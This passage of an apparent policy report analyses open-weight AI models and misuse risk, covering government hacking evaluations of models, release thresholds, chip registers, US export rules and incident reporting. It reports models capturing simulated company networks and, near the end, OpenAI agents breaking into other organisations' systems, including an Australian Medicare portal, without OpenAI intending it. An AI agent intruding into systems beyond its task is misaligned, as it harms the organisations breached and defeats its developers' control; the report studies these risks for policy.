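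The strict case assumes that the published model is as good as the private ones and that every attacker can use it. Neither was quite true in 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 a few days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had captured in April, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

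But Kimi K3 captured the whole network in one of ten attempts. CAISI takes this to mean that the model can attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, once someone gives it the order and a way in. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one on the same network costs about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models they rival.

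Missing skills matter more in biology, where novices in the randomised trial struggled with laboratory work with or without AI. Biology is also closer to the strict case, because a single group that released a contagious pathogen could start a pandemic even if nine other groups had failed. Ransomware damage grows with the number of gangs that can carry out attacks, so shutting out half of them is worthwhile.

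### How far behind open models are

If published models trail the best private ones by some months, safeguards on the private ones delay misuse by that long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On the index it used to measure ability, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

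Epoch defined catching up generously, counting an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and some companies hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. It also says that tests could overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from third parties, who may run them badly.

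For misuse, hacking ability is more relevant than a general index. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the network exercises. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI may have slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer exercises.

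A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), is slightly longer, putting GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened. Z.ai's own published scores suggest a much smaller gap, since GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. But developers have an incentive to publish the tests on which their models do well. None of these figures is a forecast, and AISI warns that its own does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

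The length of the lag can determine whether a state requires safeguards. Suppose an American safeguard costs 10 units and prevents 4 units of harm to Americans each month, until an open model of equal ability appears and attackers switch to it. With a four-month lag, the safeguard prevents 16 units of harm, so the United States gains 6 by requiring it. With a one-month lag, it prevents only 4, so a self-interested government would not require it. The break-even point is two and a half months. Even if the threat and the cost stay the same, faster publication by Chinese companies gives Washington less reason to restrain American ones.

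That calculation assumes that every attacker can use the open model as soon as it appears. Suppose instead that it appears after one month, but half of the attackers lack the hardware or skill to use it until a year has passed. The safeguard then prevents 4 units in the first month and 2 in each of the next eleven, for a total of 26. It would still be worth its cost if only one attacker in seven were unable to use the open model during those eleven months. Lack of hardware may delay attackers by at most about a year, because Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

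### Why states and companies publish

A company several months behind the leaders cannot easily charge for having the best model, but it can still win users by giving its model away, and some of them may later pay for hosting or support. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. Governments also have an interest in market share. Hedlin warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer American models might win over honest users, but attackers would still download whichever model was most useful to them.

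Countries that import AI care more about independence. Two days after Washington's June directive, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) argued that the main attraction of open weights was now certainty of supply, because no company or government can revoke a copy on the user's own machine. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" of models essential in his foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

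Published model weights arguably fit the definition of a global public good better than safety does. Copying them leaves no less for others, and the publisher can't exclude anyone. They are a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best model published. A single release can therefore supply one public good to the whole world while destroying another, the weakest-link good of keeping dangerous abilities from criminals.

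Publishing model weights has considerable benefits. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. Outsiders can test a published model without the developer's permission. Inspecting it reveals less than inspecting ordinary software, though, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that open models are a check on governments that might interfere with access to information.

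The best example on this side is a security investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, considers the defensive benefits overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

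The case for publishing weights seems convincing for most abilities. A clinic that wants to summarise its records gains a lot from a free model but nothing from that model's ability to write attack code. Security work is the exception, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Vetted access to hosted models could meet that need, but only if the vetting were quick enough to help a company under attack.

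### What governments allow

China has moved towards restriction. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading". Alibaba has since released its latest flagship model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' hacking abilities.

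A publisher can't reliably limit downloads to people inside China, so a ban on exporting a dangerous model would in practice be a ban on publishing it. Beijing seems to have its own reasons for such a ban. One analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks it increasingly regards these models' abilities as strategic assets. The ban would also make foreigners safer, since the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If China adopts the ban, it will supply part of a weakest-link good without a treaty.

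American policy has barely restricted open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish models, and The Next Web reports that the White House's newer voluntary framework, which reviews certain private models for cyber risk, apparently excludes open ones. Axios reported that by August 2026 the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Chips are one possible chokepoint, since access to them limits who can train or run a large model.

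The European Union's AI Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they come from. It exempts publishers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold individually, but the automatic rule may miss the kind of efficient open model that AISI found to be only five months behind.

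### Training on another model's answers

Part of the dispute over Chinese open models is about how they caught up. A developer can send a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim.

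If it is true, American companies are paying for research that shortens their own lead. But distillation can copy only the answers a model gives, and hosted models refuse many hacking requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing attacks. If so, a classifier that blocks a criminal also keeps the blocked ability out of the next open model, and American safeguards lengthen the lag in the abilities that matter most for misuse.

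This effect is probably temporary. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which does not require answers from another company's model. Still, American companies have commercial reasons to prevent others from copying their models, so they will try to do so without an agreement. China has much less reason to help them, since its own companies benefit from the copying.

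### Thresholds, delays and repairs

A release threshold is a level of ability above which a company does not publish a model's weights, or publishes them only under certain conditions. DeepSeek announced one on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company tests each model without the safeguards of its online service, because those are not included with the weights. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each of four risks, which include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

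| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the best hosted ones | Further risk analysis, stricter mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best hosted models | As for L2, with a documented safety margin |

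The policy could matter a great deal if DeepSeek follows it. The committee consists mainly of company staff, however, and 刘 doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro independently. That is unusual in China, where SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading companies, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

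A larger problem is that the tiers' thresholds rise as models improve. Suppose the best open model has an ability of 7 and the best hosted model 10. DeepSeek builds a model at 8, which falls in L2, and publishes it after review. A competitor using the same tiers can now publish anything below 8 under the lightest rules. When American companies host a model at 12, a model at 10 drops from L3 to L2, although it is as useful to an attacker as before. Relative tiers prevent a company from suddenly increasing the danger, but they don't limit how capable published models can eventually become.

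A threshold shared by the United States and China would therefore need fixed tests, such as how often a model captures AISI's simulated network. Each government could easily see whether the other had broken the rule, because the weights would be public. But it would find out too late, so models would have to be tested before their weights are published. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to be released. They had no power to stop Moonshot, and by September Kimi K3 was on Hedlin's list of open-weight models.

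This remedy needs both frontier states. China's restraint matters more now because its companies publish the strongest open models. An American promise would still help, because without one China might restrain its companies and see them lose users to American open models. A rule that binds both countries would remove that risk. Other countries would have to join once their companies came close to the threshold.

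Delaying release is less of a burden on a company than a permanent threshold. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners worked with the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an indefinite requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. In the earlier example, a two-week delay prevents 2 units of harm. A one-month lag would have to grow by six weeks before the American safeguard became worthwhile, and a delay that long would be expensive for a company whose model may be out of date within half a year.

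One company's delay also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The Chinese government could solve most of this problem alone by imposing the same delay on all Chinese developers. It would need US cooperation only if American companies began publishing models as strong as the Chinese ones.

Delay and lag help only if defenders use the time. AISI calls the lag a preparation period for those with access to the best hosted models. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot good.

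Open models also increase the danger that attackers will exploit published security fixes. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the developers had published the fixes but before they shipped them. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag therefore has to be long enough for defenders to write, ship and install a fix. If that takes a bank three months and a hospital eight, a lag of four to seven months protects the bank but not the hospital.

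Defence is the one remedy that needs no agreement between the frontier states. The United States can pay for finding and repairing flaws in the software that Americans use, and it gains enough from this to justify the expense even if China contributes nothing. Installing the repairs is closer to a private good, because a government that helps its own hospitals update their systems keeps most of the benefit at home.

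## Registers of chips and data centres

A government cannot recall a published model, but it can try to keep track of the hardware that people need to train and run one. Developers train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. These are the chips that a compute register would list. ("Compute" is the usual word in this field for computing power.)

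A register looks feasible because the industry is so concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the goods covered by nuclear export controls. A register could therefore start by recording chips as they leave a few factories.

### What a register would record

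A full register would list each chip's serial number, location, owner and the owner's parent company. These entries would help a government find smuggled chips. The register could also list the cloud customers who rent chips, and large training runs, so that the government knows when a company may soon have a more capable model.

Each company would report on the chips it handles. The factory reports how many it made and for which designer. The designer records the serial numbers and the buyer, which is usually a server maker or distributor. The data centre reports when chips arrive and if they leave. The regulator then compares the reports. If a distributor reports sending 1,000 chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the data centre reports receiving 900, somebody has to account for the other 100. The comparison fails if the two companies are working together, which is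 one reason to let inspectors visit.

Parts of this chain already exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, set out extra checks for companies that make and package advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Much less is known about data centres' customers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told the newspaper The Star in a written reply that his ministry had no details from data centres about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst in the article thought this understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators also rent out only floor space and power to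 companies that bring their own machines, so they may not know who uses the chips.

### Four designs

The simplest design is national reporting, where companies tell their own government what they hold or sell. In 2024, Belfield described American requirements to notify the government of large data centres, large training runs and big computing jobs for foreign customers. These rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The closest equivalent in American law at the end of 2026 is a monthly report that BIS introduced in November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its contents: the companies involved and their parents, the destination, any further users, and the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. The list doesn't include serial numbers, and the report covers only sales to American-headquartered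 companies in five countries.

Malaysia plans a broader law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the website Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. When the article appeared, the minister had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

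Cloud customer checks record who rents computing power. They entered American law in 2026, but only for some sales and customers. A January rule allowed BIS to license certain chip exports to China if the buyer screened its remote users. The November rule requires chip suppliers to find out how foreign data centres check their customers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further, in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Act had not become law when BIS issued the November rule.

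Location verification uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is still in Johor, because a chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A slow answer is less conclusive, because the network may be busy, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device in Johor. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

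An international register open to inspection exists only as a proposal. Belfield's version, a Secure Chips Agreement, would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later build security features into the chips. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules.

These designs catch different things, as three imaginary cases in Johor show.

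| Design | A company ships 1,000 chips on to China | A Chinese company rents 1,000 chips | A criminal gang rents 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| National reporting | Caught only if someone reports the move | Missed | Missed |
| Cloud customer checks | Missed | Caught if the check reaches the parent company | Missed unless checks cover small customers |
| Location verification | Caught | Missed | Missed |
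| International register with inspections | Caught if inspectors check enough chips | Caught if it lists customers | Missed unless it lists small customers |

The last column is the one that matters most for misuse by non-state actors, and none of the designs does well in it.

### Checking a register by sampling

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 1 per cent of registered chips are missing and that inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance of finding all 300 in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. This figure is almost the same whether the register lists 100,000 chips or ten million.

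But on a register of one million chips, 1 per cent is 10,000, enough for a serious training run. Smaller diversions are harder to find. If 750 chips are missing from that register, 300 checks have about a 20 per cent chance of finding a missing one, and inspectors would need about 4,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. Checking that many chips in person would be expensive, but it would be much cheaper if the chips could answer remote challenges.

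A missing chip is also weak evidence of smuggling. Chips break, and operators replace them and forget to update the records. If 1 per cent of entries contain honest mistakes, inspectors will nearly always find a discrepancy, and they will have to investigate it before accusing anyone.

Sampling a register cannot find chips that nobody registered. A company could hide 50,000 of them in a warehouse and still pass every check. To discover them, inspectors would need to compare the register's total with an independent one, such as the number of chips that left the factories. This works only for factories that report. It would miss chips made in China unless China reported them too, and it would miss many chips sold before the register began.

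### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to Chinese companies for years, but it long allowed them to rent the same chips abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in neighbouring countries met the Chinese demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

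Johari said that certain parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The best-known allegation is that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. The New York Times reported this, as *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts. Malaysian agencies are still checking the facts, and Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed, says it takes its export control obligations seriously.

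On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule against both practices. It took effect three days later and has two main parts.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or about 330 of its newer ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. If the data centre will not or cannot describe its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced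 AI Chips* (2026). The requirement also applies after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence too.

The other part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the monthly reports, but they must still comply with the rule on Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved.

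The exemption means that a Malaysian company with perfect records needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import after some paperwork. That may be reasonable if American companies are less likely to smuggle, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

BIS justifies the rule by warning that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are dangers of misuse, but the rule applies according to the customer's nationality. A Chinese hospital group would need a licence to rent a thousand chips, while a ransomware gang could rent the same number through a front company in Cyprus without one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole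 China Was Exploiting* (2026).

American policy in January also makes it hard to see misuse as the main concern. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips sold to China and began to consider applications case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) gives the limits as a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100, at about 16,000, is under the performance limit. Under further conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American users, an independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. Washington was therefore offering chips to its main rival in return for customer checks, which is roughly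 the bargain a joint register would need.

The November rule may not survive in its present form. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate chip rentals. BIS now also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

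The threshold leaves a gap too. BIS counts computing power at one data centre or across sites linked to work as one, so a Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, all of them under the limit. An operator can't discover this by checking its own customers, but combining the data from all ten in a register could reveal it. The ability to combine data across borders is the strongest practical argument for a joint register.

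### China's response

China objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries accused the United States of going against understandings between the two governments. The threat of countermeasures has some weight because a trade truce between the countries is due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

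Neither ministry discussed terrorists or criminals. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, described the rule as part of an American policy of "technological containment". Moolenaar would probably have agreed with most of that description. If officials on both sides see a register mainly as a weapon in their rivalry, it will be hard to present it to China as protection against a shared threat.

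### What kind of good a register is

If a register stops terrorists from getting the chips for an attack, it protects everyone they might have attacked, including people in countries that never joined the register. That benefit is public, but the register's owner can keep its data secret, exporters can refuse to sell chips, and cloud companies can refuse customers. Suppliers can therefore form a club that admits only countries that keep records. Belfield sees access to advanced chips as the main incentive for joining his proposed institutions.

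The Biden administration designed a club of this kind in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), its AI Diffusion Rule let 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, import advanced chips largely without restriction. Countries under an arms embargo got none, and the rest faced limits in between. BIS never enforced the rule and formally abolished it in November 2026, along with a scheme for trusted data centre operators that resembled a register more closely than anything in the new rule. Certain operators had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

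The Diffusion Rule admitted countries for being allies, whereas Belfield would admit them for having certified rules. This affects incentives, because a country can improve its records but cannot easily become an American ally. BIS now combines the two approaches, reviewing applications for the five countries partly by how effective their export controls are and how well they cooperate with American enforcement. It may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

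Malaysia offered to cooperate before BIS released the rule, though no treaty obliged it to. On 12 November, four days before the release, Johari said that the American authorities could always check with his government if they needed confirmation. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and much of that investment would lose its value without American chips.

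But Malaysia's planned disclosure will cover only GPUs under American export controls. The operator of a data centre full of Chinese chips would not have to declare them, although a criminal could run the same open-weight model on them. A supplier can make its customers keep records of its own products, but it has little power to make them record anyone else's. As Chinese chips improve, a register that the United States enforces by threatening to withhold chips will cover less of the world's computing power.

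### From one competitor's register to a joint one

A state that joins a register gives its rivals information they could use against it. A list of Chinese data centres and their chips would let American officials estimate how large a model DeepSeek could train next year and choose targets for sanctions. American companies would have similar worries about a list that Beijing could read, and both countries' armed forces would want their own computers left off the register.

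In a simple example, a joint register prevents misuse worth 5 to each country. Each pays 1 to run it and loses 6 because its rival learns what it has. Both would end up 2 worse off, so neither joins. The United States could offer China chips worth 3 to China, which would leave China 1 ahead. But if the United States thinks that giving up those chips would reduce its advantage by 3, its own loss grows from 2 to 5. Compensation works badly between rivals because what one gains is often what the other loses. Reducing the harm from disclosure is more promising. If that harm falls from 6 to 2, each country ends up 2 better off without compensation.

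Belfield mentions several ways to reduce it. Auditors could receive anonymised reports on how much a data centre is used. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, an idea he takes from Shavit (2023). A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to reply in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

A register aimed only at criminals and terrorists could reveal even less, because it could leave out military sites, where terrorists don't rent computers. A register meant to limit how fast countries develop AI could not make this exception, since a government could move its training runs to the exempt sites. Two governments that want only to stop misuse can therefore agree more easily, provided that each believes the other has no further purpose. After the November rule, China has little reason to believe this about the United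 States.

In return for joining, Beijing would probably want chips, equal access to data about American companies, and a promise that nobody would use the register to choose targets for sanctions. The promise is the hardest of these to believe while BIS both collects the data and imposes the restrictions, so a separate body would have to hold the data. Washington would want the register to include chips made in China, and a way to check them without relying on the Chinese government's word.

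Any country that gave up data in exchange for chips would also need to trust that the chips would keep coming. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States adopted a worldwide licensing system, announced that it would not enforce that system, relaxed its rules on sales to China and then tightened its rules on five other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's own announcement, describes the latest rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of division within the government, which would make it hard for a partner to know which part of the government it had made a deal with.

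The American register is therefore unlikely to expand to include China. It seems more feasible for each country to keep its own register and share a few facts from it, such as the names of customers who rented large amounts of computing power under false identities. Each country would benefit from these warnings without revealing how many chips it owned.

### How well compute tracks misuse

This effort is worthwhile only if large amounts of computing power are a good sign of danger. They are a much better sign of who can make a powerful model than of who can use one.

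The November threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. If each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about a year to train a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 × 10^24 operations. A gang that runs a finished model on a server with eight H100s uses about 1 per cent of the threshold. It may not need its own chips at all. The espionage group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 needed none because it used a hosted model. Ten thousand attempts on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network would cost about $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

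A lower threshold would cover more of these users but also far more honest ones, since startups, universities and hospitals all rent servers with eight chips. Most criminals would presumably give a false name. Customer checks would be like the checks banks make on new accounts, which help in investigating a crime afterwards but don't stop most criminals from opening an account.

Efficiency gains weaken even the link between computing power and the ability to make a dangerous model. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. Training the far more capable DeepSeek V4-Pro took about half as many. Both are well below the 10^26 operations that Belfield describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

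Belfield answers that governments need a warning before they know what a model can do. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it, but they can calculate in advance how much computing power the training will need. A threshold based on computing power also spares most companies from regulation, because only a few can afford the largest training runs. He admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if efficiency improved greatly, if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if larger models stopped getting better.

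This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to spot new dangers, which usually appear first in the largest models. It is less convincing for old dangers, because the computing power needed for any particular ability falls over time. If it halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few models, which means it would stop covering that ability even sooner.

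A joint register would therefore be most useful for identifying the companies that could soon publish a dangerous model, not the people who might misuse one. Training a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro takes about 750 H100s for a year or 9,400 for a month. A register of everyone holding at least 750 such chips would include most of the developers whose models governments might want to test before publication. Governments would have to lower the cut-off every year, and the register would give no information about models whose weights were already public.

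## Incident warnings between governments

Safeguards and registers sometimes fail, and the people who find out first are often in a different country from those in danger. Suppose a gang gets past the safeguards on an American company's model and uses it to break into the network that runs the port of Mombasa. The company finds the attack in its logs before anyone in Kenya notices. It could share what it knows as an urgent warning, a confidential technical report or an entry in a public database, each of which is a different kind of economic good.

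An urgent warning to the Kenyan government might contain only the name of the network under attack and the address the attack comes from. It would be very useful to Kenya and almost useless to Peru. Because the sending government knows who benefits, it can ask for something in return or expect a similar warning later. The warning is therefore closer to a favour between two governments than to a public good.

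A technical report explains how the gang got past the safeguards, so that other developers can close the same gap. The sender chooses who reads it, which makes it a club good. Members have a reason to keep the club small, because an attacker would also learn from the report. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, a club of five has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak and a club of fifty about a 64 per cent chance.

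A public database entry leaves out the names and the method. Researchers anywhere can use it to look for patterns, and nobody can shut them out. The database is an aggregate-effort good because its value depends on how many incidents it contains, and one missing entry hardly matters. So every company is tempted to read it without contributing.

A government may readily supply one of these and refuse another. For example, Washington could tell Beijing that criminals are inside a Chinese power station's network without explaining how the criminals got an American model to help them.

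### What existing schemes collect

Four schemes already gather information about AI incidents or about how companies handle them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor. The G7 group of large democracies asks developers to describe their safety practices through its Hiroshima process. The European Union's AI Act requires some reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a confidential sharing agreement among its members.

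| Scheme | What participants report | Who receives it | How much they have shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Nothing compulsory; the OECD gathers cases from news coverage | Everyone | Thousands of entries, all from published news |
| G7 Hiroshima process | How they manage risks, on a voluntary questionnaire | Everyone | Answers from 20 organisations in the first round, in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Unknown to outsiders, because the reports are confidential |
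| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other member companies | Unknown to outsiders, for the same reason |

The OECD monitor suffers from free riding, as one would expect of a public database. It relies on journalists rather than contributions, so it misses whatever companies manage to keep quiet. In 2025 the OECD also published a common form for reporting incidents. No company has to use the form, and those that do must complete only 7 of its 29 items. The G7 questionnaire covers procedures, so a company can complete it without disclosing any incidents.

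Only the European scheme is backed by a legal duty. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act gives developers two days to report such a disruption and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved. These deadlines are short enough for an urgent warning. However, the report goes to Brussels, and the Act doesn't require anyone to pass it on to countries outside the EU, so Kenya might not be told about the attack on its port.

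### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how quickly information travels when that choice is left to the company. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without OpenAI intending it, so these were failures of control rather than deliberate misuse.

In June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Straits Times describes the target as an Australian government data portal and lists it among several websites that OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked.

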